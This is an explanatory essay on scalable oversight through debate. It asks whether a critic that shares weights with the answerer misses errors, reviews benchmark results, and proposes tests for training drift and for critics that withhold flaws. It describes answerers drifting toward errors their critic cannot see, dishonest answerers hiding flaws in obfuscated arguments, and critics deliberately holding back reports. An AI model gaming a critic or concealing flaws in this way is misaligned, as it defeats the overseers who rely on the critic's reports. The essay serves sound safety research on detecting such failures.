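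Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a checker can often test a solution using only what it contains. It helped less with factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. So the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a subject where a copy's blind spots are probably smaller than average.

A model can seem blind to its own errors because those errors are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Without the GPT-5 result, readers would have attributed Gemini's poor performance to self-checking, when the errors in its solutions may have been harder to find.

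*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this problem statistically by comparing only answers known to be wrong, on questions about medical images, and adjusting for how lenient each checker is and how easily each model's errors pass in general. All six checkers still accepted their own errors more often than those of other models. This is the best evidence here that sharing a model in itself makes errors harder to catch. The cause could be a shared blind spot or a preference for a familiar style, so the result doesn't show whether the checkers failed to detect the errors or were unwilling to reject them.

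### The same error from inside and outside

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct their own errors because they lack the knowledge or for some other reason. It places the same wrong answer to the same question either in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently knows enough to correct it, so if it fails to do so in its own turn, the failure must have another cause.

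Tsui's measure is 1 − P/Q, where P is the share of cases in which a model recovers the right answer after its own error and Q is the share after a user's error. On school mathematics, one small Llama model that Tsui had fine-tuned scored 0.35, with P at 36% and Q at 56%. The average across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering was 0.645. Tsui calls this a "Self-Correction Blind Spot", a confusing name here because it covers precisely the errors that the models could detect.

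This kind of failure was easy to fix. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89% on average. Fine-tuning the small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Over 98% of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they can't have helped mainly by teaching it. Models trained to reason at length already showed little or no gap. Tsui traces the problem to training data in which people almost never make a mistake and then correct it.

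A debate critic reads the answer as outside input, so it should mostly avoid this problem. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session for this reason, but it doesn't measure the gap directly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which used 150 planted errors, reviews scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one. Both scores are low, so most of the difficulty remained even when the work was presented as someone else's.

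Tsui's result on natural errors is more relevant to a critic that shares weights with the answerer. Models that had left their own mistakes uncorrected caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them when the same mistakes were presented from outside. If the critic in the table detected 10.8% of the answerer's errors and reported every error it detected, 17.8% of answers would still be wrong, compared with 20% without a critic.

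That would be a very poor critic, and a current one would probably do better. The models did not reason at length, and Tsui counted a success only if the model went on to reach the right answer, whereas a critic can expose an error without solving the problem. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on what the models had the knowledge to catch. Nobody knows how many of the other 90% or so of errors were beyond the models' ability and how many they could have caught with a better prompt.

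### Can reward build the missing skill?

So far d has been a fixed number, but a defender of zero-sum rewards can fairly argue that training changes it. Few flaws are strictly invisible. A critic may notice a certain kind of error in one attempt out of twenty, when it happens to test the right special case. If it reports the error and the judge agrees, training reinforces the reasoning that found the error, and the critic tests special cases more often. On this view, the reward improves the critic's ability to detect flaws as well as its willingness to report them, provided it sometimes succeeds.

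An experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Their critic's reward had levelled off early in the debate runs, so they trained a critic to classify answers by their true labels. The model could still improve when the reward clearly indicated which answers were right.

In debate, though, the reward comes from the judge, and the critic that had to bring the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues point to two reasons: the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change, and the task was difficult. This critic had to persuade the judge that right answers were right and wrong ones wrong, whereas an ordinary debate critic only argues against the answer.

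The judge also ruled only on the final answer. A critic might find a real gap in the reasoning, but the answer could still be right, so the judge may have to work out the correct answer independently. The chance that the judge accepts a true report is therefore a third factor in the formula. If it is only 80%, the slightly lenient critic lets through 12.8% of wrong answers instead of 11%.

Kenton and colleagues published learning curves for these two critics, but not the number of flaws each found. The result supports the claim that training can make a critic better at detecting flaws, but it doesn't show that training on a judge's verdicts alone would be enough. It also leaves open whether the first critic acquired a new skill or just learned to use one it already had.

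### Errors that survive the critic

The same reward also trains the answerer, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0.2 if the critic reports the flaw and 0.9 if it doesn't, and a right answer also earns 0.9. Training then discourages only the errors that the critic can see. If it removes all of those errors in the first example, the answerer's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the critic's catch rate falls from one half to zero because it can't see any of the errors that remain.

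Training may also increase the rate of errors that the critic cannot see, which is the more serious problem. On a hard question, an honest attempt might succeed 30% of the time and otherwise contain an error that the critic can see. If a correct answer earns 0.9 and a visibly wrong one earns 0.2, honest attempts earn 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 on average. An answer with an error the critic cannot see also earns 0.9, so if the answerer ever produces one, training will favour it over honest attempts.

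Shared weights could make this worse, because whatever leads the model to write such an answer may also make it look right to the critic. The answerer doesn't need to intend any of this. A critic that gets better at detecting flaws counteracts the problem, so the outcome depends on which role learns faster. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics, so it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger as models grow.

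No published debate run directly tests whether the answerer drifts toward blind spots it shares with the critic. In a related comparison of Qwen models before and after training that included reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues found that the trained versions solved more problems but were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. This fits the idea that training removes the errors a model can recognise and leaves the rest. However, the training didn't involve a critic in a debate, so the result can't show that a critic's reward causes the drift.

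The judge's stability in the Gemini runs is evidence against a large drift by the answerer toward errors that neither the critic nor the judge could see. Such a drift should have reduced the judge's agreement with the truth, but that agreement held up much better than in the runs without a critic. A slow drift could still have escaped notice. Kenton and colleagues also mention that the judge had similar architecture and training data to the model it judged, so some errors may have been invisible to all three roles.

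A developer could test for drift by collecting wrong answers from early and late in a training run and giving both sets to two critics, one saved from the run and one from an unrelated model. If the late errors are just harder, both critics should catch fewer of them. If the saved critic's catch rate falls much more than the other's, the answerer has probably moved toward errors that its own critic misses.

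### Flaws that no critic can locate

A better critic would not help against the obfuscated arguments UK AISI describes. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) credits a 2020 analysis by Barnes with identifying the problem. A dishonest answerer breaks a claim into parts and hides the flaw in one that is easy to state but too hard for anyone to refute. For instance, it could make a simple arithmetic claim depend on discrete logarithms, which nobody knows how to compute quickly for large numbers.

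The critic may be quite sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which part of the argument is wrong. If the judge accepts "there is a mistake in here somewhere" as an objection, a critic can use it just as well against any long, honest argument, but if the judge rejects it, the dishonest answerer wins.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, gives the second player, the estimator, an easier task because it never has to locate the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats on that subclaim until what remains is simple enough to check.

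If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, an estimator that cannot tell which step is wrong can give each one a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the conclusion's probability is then only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can give the conclusion a low probability without claiming that any particular step is false, and the prover gains little by challenging a figure of 99%.

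This protection limits the guarantee for honest provers to arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. The 100-step argument fails that condition, since raising each step from 99% to 100% raises the conclusion's probability from 37% to 100%. The guarantee would therefore not cover an honest answerer whose only proof is long and fragile.

Guan and Hou trained two one-billion-parameter Llama models to play these roles on reading-comprehension questions. They report that the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and they blame a mismatch between the theory's equilibria and what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They trained for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, and even before training the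 estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. It is also unclear whether larger models would fail for the reason they suggest or do better.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A critic that reports a certain kind of flaw even once, with a correct explanation, can detect that kind of flaw at least occasionally. A thousand attempts without such a report are harder to interpret, because the critic may be unable to detect the flaw or may be holding back very consistently. Tests of ability should therefore try to produce a success by giving the critic less reason or opportunity to hold back.

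In one such test, based on Tsui's method, a developer could show the critic the same flaw in an answer from a copy of itself and in an answer from a different model, rewritten so that the style doesn't reveal who wrote it. If the critic reports the flaw only in the other model's answer, lack of knowledge can't explain the omission. Labeling the author may not be enough, since Khullar and colleagues found that such labels had little effect by themselves.

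Hints can help show why a critic missed a flaw. The developer first asks for any flaw, then says which paragraph contains it, and finally gives the exact line. If the critic can explain the flaw only after seeing the line, it understands the mistake but can't find it unaided, and longer searches or practice might help. If it still defends the line, it probably lacks the relevant knowledge. A critic hiding the flaw could also defend the line, but it would have to keep giving a false account of a specific step under direct questioning, which may be harder than leaving the step out of a critique.

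The developer can also compare the flaws the critic reports in debate with those a copy of it reports after brief training on true labels. If a few hundred labelled examples are enough for the copy to identify flaws that the debate critic did not report, the critic probably had the ability already. Slow improvement over a long training run suggests that the copy learned it during training. This test works poorly against a model that resists training, and the labels limit it to flaws that people already know about.

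UK AISI's suggested comparison with a weaker, trusted model can also be used here. But the weaker model could just have different blind spots, so the comparison is most informative when the flaws are simple and the stronger critic reports similar ones elsewhere.

### Giving the critic more to work with

The most obvious way to raise d is to add a critic from another model family. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, the shared-weight critic detects half of those errors, and the second critic detects 60%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of errors, so 4% of all answers are wrong and get through. If the second critic catches everything the first does and a little more, together they detect only 60% of errors, and 8% of all answers are wrong and get through. The benefit of adding the second critic therefore depends on how much its misses overlap with the first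 critic's, as well as on its own detection rate.

Lu and colleagues' results favour using a critic from another model family, while Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues give reason to expect less benefit from this as models improve. A weak critic from another family may not help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the best reviewer from another family scored 32.3% on planted errors, not significantly more than the 28.6% for the same model in a fresh session, and a lightweight reviewer from another family scored only 24.0%. But planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model would make itself, so this comparison may understate the value of an independent critic.

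Tools can expose errors that look plausible to every model. Kenton and colleagues ruled out calculators, search and running code in their prompts. In their problem about the boss and the secretary, a short program listing every possible typing order would have shown that there are 704, not 128. The critic still has to think of the right test and set it up correctly, and if it is a copy of the answerer and misreads the question in the same way, its program may contain the same mistake.

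Developers can train the critic on errors planted by people or other models, so that the correct response is known. Redwood Research proposed this training to stop critics from withholding flaws, but it could also improve detection, especially if a different model family supplies errors that the critic wouldn't have made. The developer should then measure progress on new mistakes by the current answerer. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it is when judging its own model's work.
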